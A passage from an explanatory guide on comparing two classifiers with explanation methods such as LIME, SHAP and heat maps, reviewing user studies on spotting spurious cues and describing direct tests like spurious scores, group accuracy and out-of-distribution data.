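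Li and Lee also describe anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and others. An anchor is an if-then rule. As long as its condition holds, the prediction almost always stays the same when the rest of the input changes. In the worked example, "Posting" is an anchor for model A, since every copy containing it gets at least 0.85, and "atheism" is one for model B. A rule shows more clearly than a weight which other inputs it applies to. A reader can learn little about the next review from the weight of "not" in one review, because the word can make a sentence more positive or more negative depending on what follows.

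Two models are quicker to compare using a single figure for each feature across the whole model than using many separate explanations. One such figure is how much accuracy falls when a feature is shuffled among the held-out examples. Shuffling the cue in the earlier worked example would cut the cue classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 50% and leave the content classifier's unchanged. This method directly ranks two models by how much they use a given feature. However, it doesn't show which examples a feature matters for, and it can understate a feature's importance when another carries the same information. Another way is to train a linear model to imitate the whole classifier. Galinkin describes an experiment by Arora and others in which people edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a language model, less confident in its classification. The weights of a linear model trained on BERT's predictions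 helped them do this, but LIME explanations did not.

Concept-based explanations deal with ideas such as "snow" or "old photograph" that no single pixel or word captures. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, finds a pattern in the network's internal activity that separates them, and measures how strongly the output responds to that pattern. The researcher can then compare two networks on the same concept even though they represent it differently. However, this requires access to the internal activity of both networks, and the researcher has to think of the concept beforehand.

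It can also help to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, by estimating how the output would have differed without each one. This is most useful when the two models learned from different data, as the two religion classifiers did. If a model's prediction for a web page depends mainly on posts that share only a header line with it, the problem is probably in the training set. The reader still has to work out what the examples share. Calculating each example's influence exactly would require retraining the model without it, so in practice these methods use approximations.

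Some models need no separate explanation. A person can read a linear model with six features, a small decision tree or a short list of rules directly and in full, and can compare two such models weight by weight or rule by rule. This works less well for text. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model limited to five or ten features is unsuitable for it, while one with thousands of small weights is unreadable.

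### Random variation and hidden cues

LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction because it draws its copies at random. The three word weights estimated from Li and Lee's five copies could easily change with another draw. Using more copies reduces the random error, but halving it takes about four times as many. For very short texts, one can avoid the error completely by running the model on every possible copy, as in the worked example. With a fast model, this is practical for texts of up to about 20 different words.

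Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often each feature appeared among the top few. For a post about atheism or Christianity, different runs could select different words. For one post in a comparison of electronics with cryptography, every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Zhang and colleagues consider these words meaningful and say they make the model look credible. But "sternlight" looks like the surname of a regular poster, and Netcom was an internet provider, so these two words may be the same kind of accident as "keith" and "livesey". A stable explanation can still point to a bad feature or be misread.

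Explanations also vary with the kernel width. On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues divided the inputs into six regions, with different features deciding the label in each. LIME often picked the features that marked the borders between regions instead of those that mattered around the input. When they sampled ten times closer to one of the inputs, the right features appeared. Which explanation is more useful depends on whether the question is about one case or the model more generally, and there is no good rule for setting the width. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) cites earlier work on other kinds of data showing that some widths can make a feature's weight cancel out. If two models are explained with different widths, a suspicious word could therefore disappear from one explanation even if both models rely on it equally.

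More altered copies of an input cannot reveal a cue that the readable representation cannot express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out one patch leaves the others just as brown, so no single patch explains the prediction. Lists of words also miss some cues, such as word order, and a classifier that relies on text length might produce an explanation with small weights on many harmless words. In a comparison, this favours the model whose bad cue is harder to see. The explanation for a network that recognises wolves by snow will highlight the snow, while the explanation for one that relies on the tone of the whole image may look sensible. Someone who suspects such a cue can add it to the representation by hand, for instance with a mark for whether the photograph has its original colours or neutral ones.

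A linear fit can also be poor even close to the input, as the "not good" example suggests. LIME can report how well g matched the classifier on the altered copies. A large error for either model is a reason to distrust the comparison. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with a similar explainer for text, recommends deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes.

Galinkin concludes that relying on current explanation methods may be worse than not using them, partly because people believe even wrong explanations and because a developer can build a model to produce pleasing ones. The second reason matters when one of the two models comes from a vendor with something to hide. The conclusion seems too strong for someone who treats an explanation as something to investigate rather than a final answer.

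### Explanations that differ between model families

Two models can agree on a prediction and still get quite different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens on 24 tabular datasets with 4 to 856 features, from fields including medicine, credit and physics. Four of the five models trained on each dataset were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. Training each model with three random seeds gave 360 models in total.

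The study compared explanations only on test cases that all five models put in the same class, on average 68% of the cases. For each of these, it ranked the features by their SHAP values and calculated the correlation between the rankings for all ten pairs of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Thackshanaramana repeated the analysis with LIME on five of the datasets.

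| Pair | Mean correlation with SHAP, 24 datasets | Mean correlation with LIME, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree models | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| Tree model and logistic regression | 0.415 | 0.580 |

Over all pairs, 35.4% of the SHAP comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, and in about 77% at least one of the three most important features differed. The share below 0.5 varied a great deal between datasets. It was 12.3% for a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856. In COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, the main factor for people whom both models rated as high-risk was prior convictions in XGBoost's explanations and age in logistic regression's.

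Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, whatever the other features are. A tree model can treat prior convictions differently for young and old defendants, and its SHAP values reflect that. Thackshanaramana gives a proof that the gap will not vanish with more data if the outcome depends on such combinations of features. The models also agreed only on the class. One may have given a case a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95, and there is no reason to expect the same features to account for both.

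But some of the gap may come from the explainers, because the study used Tree SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. With LIME for both, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261, though on fewer datasets. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the effect may be partly specific to SHAP. Random error in Kernel SHAP is probably not the main cause, because its values varied little across repeated runs on the same input.

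Thackshanaramana relies most on a second experiment, which held the training and test data fixed on each of 20 datasets. XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because XGBoost makes little or no use of random numbers with its default settings, so the reseeded models were probably identical. Comparing two different kinds of tree model on the same split would have shown more about the effect of the model family.

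Neural networks only partly fit the pattern. In another comparison, explanations from pairs of networks had a mean correlation of 0.552, not much higher than the 0.509 between networks and tree models. Retraining a network can apparently change its explanations almost as much as replacing it with another kind of model.

Weak correlation between two models' explanations is normal and gives no reason to prefer either model. A difference is useful evidence when one model gives clearly more weight to a particular feature that somebody has grounds to distrust. Explaining a few retrained copies of each model shows how large a difference can arise by chance. If "Posting" has a weight between 0.40 and 0.48 in every copy of one model and between 0 and 0.05 in every copy of the other, random variation between training runs does not explain the gap.

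### Settings to hold equal

The explanations of the two models should cover the same inputs and use the same method and readable representation. If one model strips headers before classifying, the explainer should still start from the full text for both. The header words will then correctly get a weight of zero for that model, instead of being left out of the analysis.

For LIME, the following settings also need to match:

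| Setting | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Altered copies (number and random seed) | Chance differences between the copies look like differences between the models |
| Distance measure and kernel width | One explanation describes behaviour close to the input, the other describes it further away |
| Number of words K | A cue appears for one model only because its list is longer |
| Rule for choosing the words | The two lists contain words selected for different reasons |
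| Class explained | The signs of the weights point in opposite directions |
| Output scale | Weights on probabilities and weights on raw scores are in different units |

Using default settings doesn't guarantee that two models' explanations are comparable. According to KDnuggets' *Explain NLP Models with LIME* (2022), the LIME software uses a kernel width of 25 for text and selects words by one method when the number requested is 6 or less and by another when it is larger. Asking for six words from one model and ten from the other therefore changes the selection method as well as the length of the list. The effect of the kernel width also depends on the scale on which the software measures distance, so using 25 in another program may give quite different results.

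Even on the same scale, a cautious model whose probabilities stay between 0.4 and 0.6 tends to have smaller weights than a confident one, so it helps to give each word's share of the total weight alongside the weight itself. In the worked example, "Posting" makes up 90% of the total for model A and 4% for model B. The comparison should also be repeated with several seeds, using the same seed for both models each time. A difference that changes sign between seeds is too uncertain to influence the choice.

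## Ask people to choose from the explanations

Explanations help with the choice only if the people who read them tend to pick the better model. Researchers have tested this with simulated users, crowd workers, students and machine learning practitioners. Early experiments were encouraging, but later ones found little or no benefit.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first used a computer program to simulate the person choosing. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, each labelled positive or negative, and added ten meaningless features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped to predict the label. If all ten were more common in the same class and occurred independently, a classifier that used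 only these features would be right about 68% of the time in validation and 50% of the time in the test.

The researchers trained random forests in pairs until they had a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. The simulated user read some explanations from each forest and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then distrusted each validation prediction that would change without the marked features, and picked the forest with fewer distrusted predictions.

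Across 800 runs, this procedure picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. With a third method, based on gradients, it did only slightly better than guessing.

In *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment to test a variant of LIME that also gives weights to pairs of words. The variant and LIME did about equally well, and the greedy method did worse. This may not be an independent confirmation, because in a related experiment the paper's scores for the greedy method exactly match those of Ribeiro and colleagues, even where the two papers name different kinds of classifier.

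The simulated user never mistakes a bad feature for a good one, and it applies what it has learned to every validation review. Its success means LIME explanations contain enough information to choose between two models, but people may not be able to find that information.

### Crowd workers and the two religion classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw six documents, with explanations from the original and cleaned religion classifiers side by side. Each explanation had at most six words. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the side on which each classifier appeared, then asked the workers which classifier would do better in the real world.

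Four groups of 100 workers saw explanations from LIME or the greedy method, for documents chosen at random or by submodular pick. All four groups were good at identifying the cleaned classifier. Submodular pick helped a lot, and LIME did better than the greedy method with both ways of choosing documents.

No group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanations added. In the study by Groce and others, people without explanations missed the problem, which suggests that the explanations added a lot. Ribeiro and colleagues also do not report telling the workers that the original classifier had scored higher in validation. Some workers might have chosen differently if they had known.

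All 400 workers judged the same pair of classifiers, so the results show fairly precisely how people choose between those two, but give little idea of how they would do with another pair. The bad words were also unusually easy to spot.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

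Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the influential patches, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

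| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The drop in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. If seven students changed their minds, all in the same direction, that is like seven coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens about once in 64 tries. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The students looked at the same photographs and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time even without the explanations. Being asked again may also have suggested to them that something was wrong.

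The experiment didn't include a sound classifier either, so trust would also have dropped if explanations made people distrust every model. The number who mentioned snow is more convincing than the drop in trust, because it shows how many people found the fault. Yet at least one student must have mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier, since 25 of the 27 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

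### Two networks with identical predictions

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for explaining image classifiers with heat maps, which are feature attributions drawn over the picture. The researchers asked 54 crowd workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, on images where both predicted the same object. VGG-16 is the stronger network, scoring 79.09 to AlexNet's 69.20 on PASCAL, a standard set of photographs. Each worker saw one explanation from each network and rated how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable).

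The average rating was 1.00 with an older method, Guided Backpropagation, and 1.27 when it was combined with the new method. Since the predictions were identical, the workers could only have based these ratings on the explanations. A shorter paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), describes the second rating as "clearly more reliable", but 1.27 is closer to "slightly more reliable".

Accuracy alone would have led to the same choice, so the experiment does not show that heat maps can correct a misleading accuracy score. The workers may also simply have preferred the network with the neater heat maps. If so, they would wrongly choose a network that relies on a hospital's label, which produces a neat heat map, over one that relies on a diffuse area of the lung.

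### No clear gain even from an ideal explanation

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included the control group that the earlier experiments lacked. They trained one network to detect trains and buses, and a second for the same task with the wrong pictures, labelling cars, vans and trucks as positive examples. The participants, who had some experience of machine learning, studied 32 example images with both networks' predictions and confidence. They then answered questions about which network was more likely to be right on a new image and which they would deploy at a station.

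Some participants saw no explanations, some saw them only with the 32 examples, and some also saw them with the questions. Two of the explanation methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, produce ordinary heat maps. The third was an artificial "oracle", whose highlighting followed simple rules that always gave away the right answer. Participants even saw a picture of the difference between the two networks' maps. Without explanations, 67.8% of the answers were correct. The results with explanations were as follows:

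| Explanation | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these differs significantly from 67.8% after a correction for six comparisons. The closest to significance was SmoothGrad at 48.9%, where participants did worse than those without explanations. Its p-value was 0.010, and the threshold was 0.0083.

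The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Im and colleagues recruited 43 people, excluded one and divided the remaining 42 among seven conditions, with about six in each. The 67.8% corresponds to 61 correct answers out of 90, and its margin of error of 9.7 points assumes that those answers were independent. But they came from only six people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the true margin is probably wider. Even with independent answers, a study of this size could reliably detect only an improvement of about 20 points or more. The researchers say they could not have detected very small improvements.

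The written answers are more informative. The main difference between the networks was that one responded to cars. About 17% of participants without explanations mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary heat maps and 42% of those with the oracle. The oracle therefore seems to have helped people describe the fault, though they did not choose significantly better. Others misread it, including one participant who decided that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears".

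In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Blurring never changed the answer when the network had found no train or bus in the image. Five of the six people without explanations described this simple pattern, but only 12.5% of those with ordinary heat maps did. The samples were small, but the result suggests that explanations can distract people from patterns that are already obvious from the predictions.

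### Faults that people do not know to look for

In the experiments with religious posts and huskies, the researchers knew what the bad feature was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help people who don't know the bad feature. They planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue marked one class in the training data. They then added the cue to clean images to check that some networks relied on it and others did not.

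For the study of users, 200 participants looked at a classifier of dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, scores from TCAV (a concept-based method), the most influential training images, or no explanations at all. The median ratings were:

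| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Model relying on the cue, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Model relying on the cue, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the bad models with any explanation method. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Even among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the bad models.

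The table is a little less discouraging for somebody choosing between two models. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a median rating one point higher than the bad one, while those who saw no explanations gave both models the same median. So ratings too vague to reject a bad model might still rank it below a sound one. This is tentative, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse and the published tests compare types of explanation, not the two models.

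The researchers also measured how closely heat maps resembled a picture that highlighted only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above about 0.75 counts as highly similar. For dog photographs with a tag, four heat map methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on networks that did not. The heat maps therefore raised false alarms by suggesting that sound networks relied on the tag. They also failed to reveal when a network relied on the blurred background, scoring only 0.13 to 0.35 across all three sets of images. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

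TCAV still depends on someone thinking of the right concept, and automatic searches don't yet solve this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The reply to Adebayo and colleagues

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations often do contain information about unknown cues, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of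 each, where guessing would score 50%.

They did this with two collections of computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, heat maps revealed the bad networks at least 98% of the time, even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heat maps show no obvious sign that a person could use to recognize a bad network.

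They also criticise how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In a made-up example, one set of heat maps highlighted exactly the right region and another consisted of random noise. A similarity score meant to show whether an explanation would alert the user was 0.991 for the first and 0.996 for the second, so it did not separate the useful explanations from the useless ones. The trained classifier did separate them, with an accuracy of 82% on the ideal heat maps and 51% on the noise.

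This is a good objection to the similarity scores, but not to the study of 200 people, which did not depend on them. The reply involved no human participants. Its classifier also learned from networks already known to rely on the same cue. A reviewer would not have those networks, and anyone who could supply them would already know what to look for. The two papers are compatible if the explanations contain the information but people cannot read it, which is close to what Cardozo and colleagues conclude.

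### Why the results differ

The experiments on people differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Form of the explanation | Display | Could people see the fault without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion classifiers (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Words | Two models side by side | Probably not |
| Husky and wolf (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Image patches | One model | 12 of 27 did |
| VGG-16 and AlexNet (*Grad-CAM*) | Heat maps | Two models side by side | No, the predictions were identical |
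| Trains and buses (Im and colleagues) | Heat maps | Two models together | Partly, from the mistakes |
| Dog breeds (Adebayo and colleagues) | Heat maps, concept scores or training images | One model at a time | Apparently not |

The form of the explanation probably matters. A word such as "Posting" identifies what the model used, whereas a heat map only shows which part of the image it used. A heat map is enough to identify snow, which fills a patch that anybody can name. But a highlighted animal could mean that the network relied on its shape, its colour or its fur, and no region stands out when the cue is a blur across the background. TCAV, the one method that led informed participants to reject a bad model, scores a named concept.

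Readable explanations do not guarantee good decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which people matched documents. Those who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods mostly found the highlights helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw none. In another study, fraud analysts at the company Feedzai judged online purchases no better with LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone. People in both studies had to decide individual cases. Knowing why a model gave its answer may not help with that, but it bears more directly on which of two models to use.

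Explanations also help less when the predictions already reveal the fault. In the train and bus study, participants could count each network's mistakes, and one participant described doing so. There were few mistakes to count on the newsgroup posts, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time has about a 69% chance of making none on six randomly chosen posts.

Seeing two models side by side may help a reader notice that one relies on something the other ignores. It also gives some protection against false alarms. If a method highlights the hospital tag whichever network it explains, both heat maps will show the tag, and the reader will have no reason to single out either network. But showing the models together was not enough in the train and bus study.

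The examples shown matter too. In the husky experiment, the ten photographs included both a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. If readers see only images without a cue such as snow, the explanations cannot show it to them.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows what the cue is. But the crowd workers did not need to know about "Posting" in advance, because they recognised it as irrelevant when they saw it. An unknown cue can therefore be one that people would recognise at once or one that they would overlook even when looking at it. The religion experiment is evidence about the first kind, and the blurred backgrounds are an example of the second.

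People probably choose well when the explanations isolate the bad feature, the reader can name it, and it is plainly irrelevant to the task. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the conditions one at a time. The train and bus study is too small to count heavily against the positive results, and its researchers note that they did not test spurious correlations.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) similarly holds that ordinary explanations do not always help people choose a model. It asked people who were not AI experts to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers, using images selected so that the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. This selection makes the task a fair test of whether people understand explanations, but the task does not measure how often more accurate models have more reasonable explanations in ordinary use.

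### How to run a review

The reviewers should know the subject, where the model will be used and, ideally, how the data was collected. Basic knowledge of religion was enough to judge the newsgroup words, but a chest X-ray may need a radiologist to judge the highlighted area and a technician to recognise the mark of a particular scanner.

Each reviewer should see the two models' explanations side by side, without the models' names or accuracy scores. Randomising the sides and the order of the inputs for each reviewer keeps a preference for one side or for early examples from favouring a model. Order may not matter much. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people across two experiments corrected boxes meant to show where a classifier had found a face. Showing the wrong boxes early or late had only small effects on the quality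 of the corrections. But people can recognise a face even in a blurred photograph, whereas a reviewer comparing two models has no such obvious standard.

Each suspicious feature should appear in some of the inputs. For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the class that the model is suspected of linking to the feature. For example, to check whether a hospital tag makes a network predict arthritis, the reviewer needs images with the tag and an explanation of the "arthritis" output. It also helps to include images that break the usual pattern, such as a husky in snow.

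Some reviewers should see only the inputs and predictions. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the explanations helped, did nothing or made the choice worse. People's own impressions of whether explanations helped are a poor substitute, as the document-matching study shows. A review could also borrow a check from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), in which participants studied five images with a model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers on seven new ones. Reviewers who cannot do this better than people who saw no explanations have probably not understood the model.

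Two extra comparisons can show how far to trust the reviewers. Comparing a model with a copy that has a planted cue shows how often reviewers notice the cue. Comparing two retrained copies of a sound model shows how often they find a fault that isn't there. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers object to 80% of models with a bad cue and 30% of models without one. If half of all candidate models have a bad cue, about 73% of the objections will be justified. If only a tenth do, about 23% will be.

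A vote among a few reviewers is weak evidence. If six people choose by tossing a coin, at least five will pick the better model about 11% of the time. With 30 people, at least 23 will do so only about 0.3% of the time. But 30 reviewers who all read the same six documents will still miss a cue that appears in none of them, so it is usually better to give each reviewer different documents.

Reviewers' reasons are more useful than their votes. Reviewers should write down which feature worries them before they discuss it, and the answers should be sorted by somebody who doesn't know which model is which, as the three evaluators did in the husky experiment. Only one reviewer needs to notice a bad feature. In the train and bus study, 12.5% of those with ordinary heat maps mentioned the main fault. If six such people worked independently, the chance that at least one would mention it is about 55%.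 At the oracle's rate of 42%, the chance would be about 96%. Some of the other features they name will not be real faults, but these do little harm if somebody tests each one on the models before anyone acts on it.

When there are many explanation methods, a simulated user can narrow them down before people review them. Chen and Talwalkar recommend training a program on the same information people would see and checking whether it can make the right decision. In the fraud study, this gave the same negative result as the analysts did. If the program fails, the explanations probably lack the necessary information. Even if it succeeds, people may be unable to see what it found, as with the heat maps of Cardozo and colleagues.

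## Test whether the model really relies on the suspected feature

A reviewer's note that a model "seems to be using the hospital tag" is a hypothesis that an explanation cannot confirm. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations can raise false alarms and miss real cues, so a reviewer who trusts a heat map alone could reject a sound model or deploy a bad one.

A direct test uses the model's predictions instead of an explanation of them. One can change the feature and see whether the prediction changes, measure accuracy on examples where the feature points to the wrong label, or try the model on data from another source. Each test has its own weaknesses, so running more than one is worthwhile.

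### Add the feature or take it out

Adebayo and colleagues had to be sure which of their networks really relied on a planted cue, so they defined a spurious score. Start with inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to the class the cue goes with. Add the cue to each of them. The score is the share that the model then assigns to that class. If c is the cue, j its class, f(x) the model's prediction for an input x without the cue, and x + c the same input with the cue added, then

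S = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a cue if S was above 0.85, and as sound if S was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

Suppose models A and B from the LIME example each classify 1,000 held-out posts that do not contain "Posting", the word that is associated with "Atheism". The counts are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
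| Posts that the model labels "Christianity" | 520 | 510 |
| Of these, switch to "Atheism" when "Posting" is added | 390 | 15 |
| Spurious score | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Of these, switch to "Atheism" when "Tuesday" is added | 10 | 12 |

The last row is a control, needed because adding any word can change the label of a few borderline posts. A neutral word causes 12 switches, so model B's 15 are weak evidence that it relies on the suspected word. Model A's score falls between the two cut-offs, but those were meant to create clear-cut cases for an experiment. To choose between the models, it is enough to know that A depends on the word far more than B does. For a fair comparison, both scores should come from the posts that both models initially label "Christianity".

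Counting switches misses effects that don't change the label. If an added word lowers the probability of "Christianity" from 0.95 to 0.55, the word has a large effect but the label stays the same. The average change in probability is therefore worth recording too.

Adding "Posting" to a clean post tests whether the word is enough to change the prediction, while deleting it from a post that has it tests whether the prediction depends on it. The results can differ when the model has learned related cues. Newsgroup headers also contain "Host", for example, and a model that has learned both words may keep its prediction when only one is deleted. Deleting them one at a time would then wrongly suggest that the model relies on neither, so it makes sense to delete related cues together as well as separately.

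Images are harder to edit. Pasting in a tag covers part of the picture and deleting one leaves a hole, so the model may react to the damage. A plain patch of the same size in the same place can serve as the control. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, avoided much of this problem by building each picture from an item of clothing, a photographic background and a shortcut such as a coloured square in the corner. They could then measure a trained network's accuracy when shown only the clothing and when shown only the shortcut, and subtract the second from the first. The difference is positive for a network that relies mainly on the clothing. It was negative for an ordinary network trained with the coloured square, even when the square matched the label in only about half of the training pictures.

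When nobody has a particular cue in mind, a program can instead search for a small, realistic change that flips the model's answer, and a person then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that recognises smiles. In its training portraits, a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. One edit made the watermark bolder without changing the mouth, and the network changed its answer to "smiling". The change has to be visible and the picture realistic, because faint noise can also flip a network's answer without revealing anything about the features it uses.

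### Accuracy where the cue points the wrong way

Group accuracy needs no edits. It requires splitting the labelled examples according to whether the suspected feature points to the right label, and computing accuracy separately for each group. In the earlier worked example, the cue was right for 950 of 1,000 validation examples. Here is the content classifier next to one that follows the cue on 30% of inputs and the content on the rest:

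| | Cue right (950) | Cue wrong (50) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Mixed classifier | 89.5% | 59.5% | 88% |

The mixed classifier leads by three points overall but trails by more than 25 where the cue misleads. The group accuracies also show what would happen if the cue became less reliable. If it is right in a share q of deployment cases, and the accuracy within each group stays the same, then

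A_dep = q · A_right + (1 − q) · A_wrong.

For the mixed classifier this is 0.595 + 0.3q, which puts the reversal at q = 0.85, as before.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy in the worst of 16 groups was 59.0%. Each group combined one of the two labels with one of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as Muslim or black. Worst-group accuracy was 55.7% for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more extensive pretraining.

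Low accuracy in a group does not prove that the model relies on the cue, because the examples may be harder for other reasons. For example, a husky in snow might also be further from the camera. But the test uses real examples, so it is a good complement to artificial edits.

A more common difficulty is that a strong cue leaves few exceptions to test on. Delzer and Bender created this situation deliberately. They used sets of 1,000 images, 800 for training networks and 200 for validation. In one version of each set, the cue matched the label 98% of the time, which left only two validation images in each of the two groups where it didn't match. For Camelyon17, the breast cancer benchmark, the cue was the difference in tint between slides from two hospitals. The test set had 1,700 images for each of the four combinations of hospital and label.

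| | Overall accuracy | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Test | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

The validation figures correspond to two mistakes in 200 images. The network got both images in one small group wrong and both images in the other right. If it classified the two large groups almost perfectly in the test, it was right on only about 9% and 12% of the images in the two small groups, although it had got every image in one of them right in validation. Delzer and Bender probably widened this gap between validation and test results by keeping the version from the training stage with the highest validation accuracy, which favours a stage that happens to get the rare images right.

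Choosing by average group accuracy also led them to worse models. They tried many settings for methods that reduce a network's reliance on a cue, and kept the version with the highest average group accuracy in validation. For a network that detects blond hair and partly relies on gender, a correction near the input did best in validation, but a correction in a middle layer did best in the test. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6% in the test, and another that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. Validation was more reliable on simple artificial images of squares. It still overestimated accuracy there, but the version that did best in validation was usually one of the better ones in the test.

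Two examples are very unreliable because a model that is right half the time in a group will get both right a quarter of the time. With 100 examples, the standard error is at most five percentage points. If the cue fails in 2% of cases, finding 100 exceptions would mean labeling about 5,000 random examples. It takes less work to look for exceptions directly, for instance by asking for cancer slides from the hospital that mostly supplies healthy tissue.

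Group accuracy also requires knowing which examples contain the cue. A text search is enough if the cue is a word. For images, Delzer and Bender tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters a network's heat maps so that a person can label whole clusters at once. It worked well when the cue was the brightness of the background. When the cue was the watermark, it put 30 portraits in the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there, so the accuracy calculated for that group would mostly reflect portraits from other groups.

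### Data from somewhere else

The third test uses examples that other people collected in a different way. For the two religion classifiers, these were the web pages. The original classifier's accuracy fell about 17 points more on them than the cleaned one's did. This difference roughly measures how much the features that Ribeiro and colleagues removed contributed to the failure.

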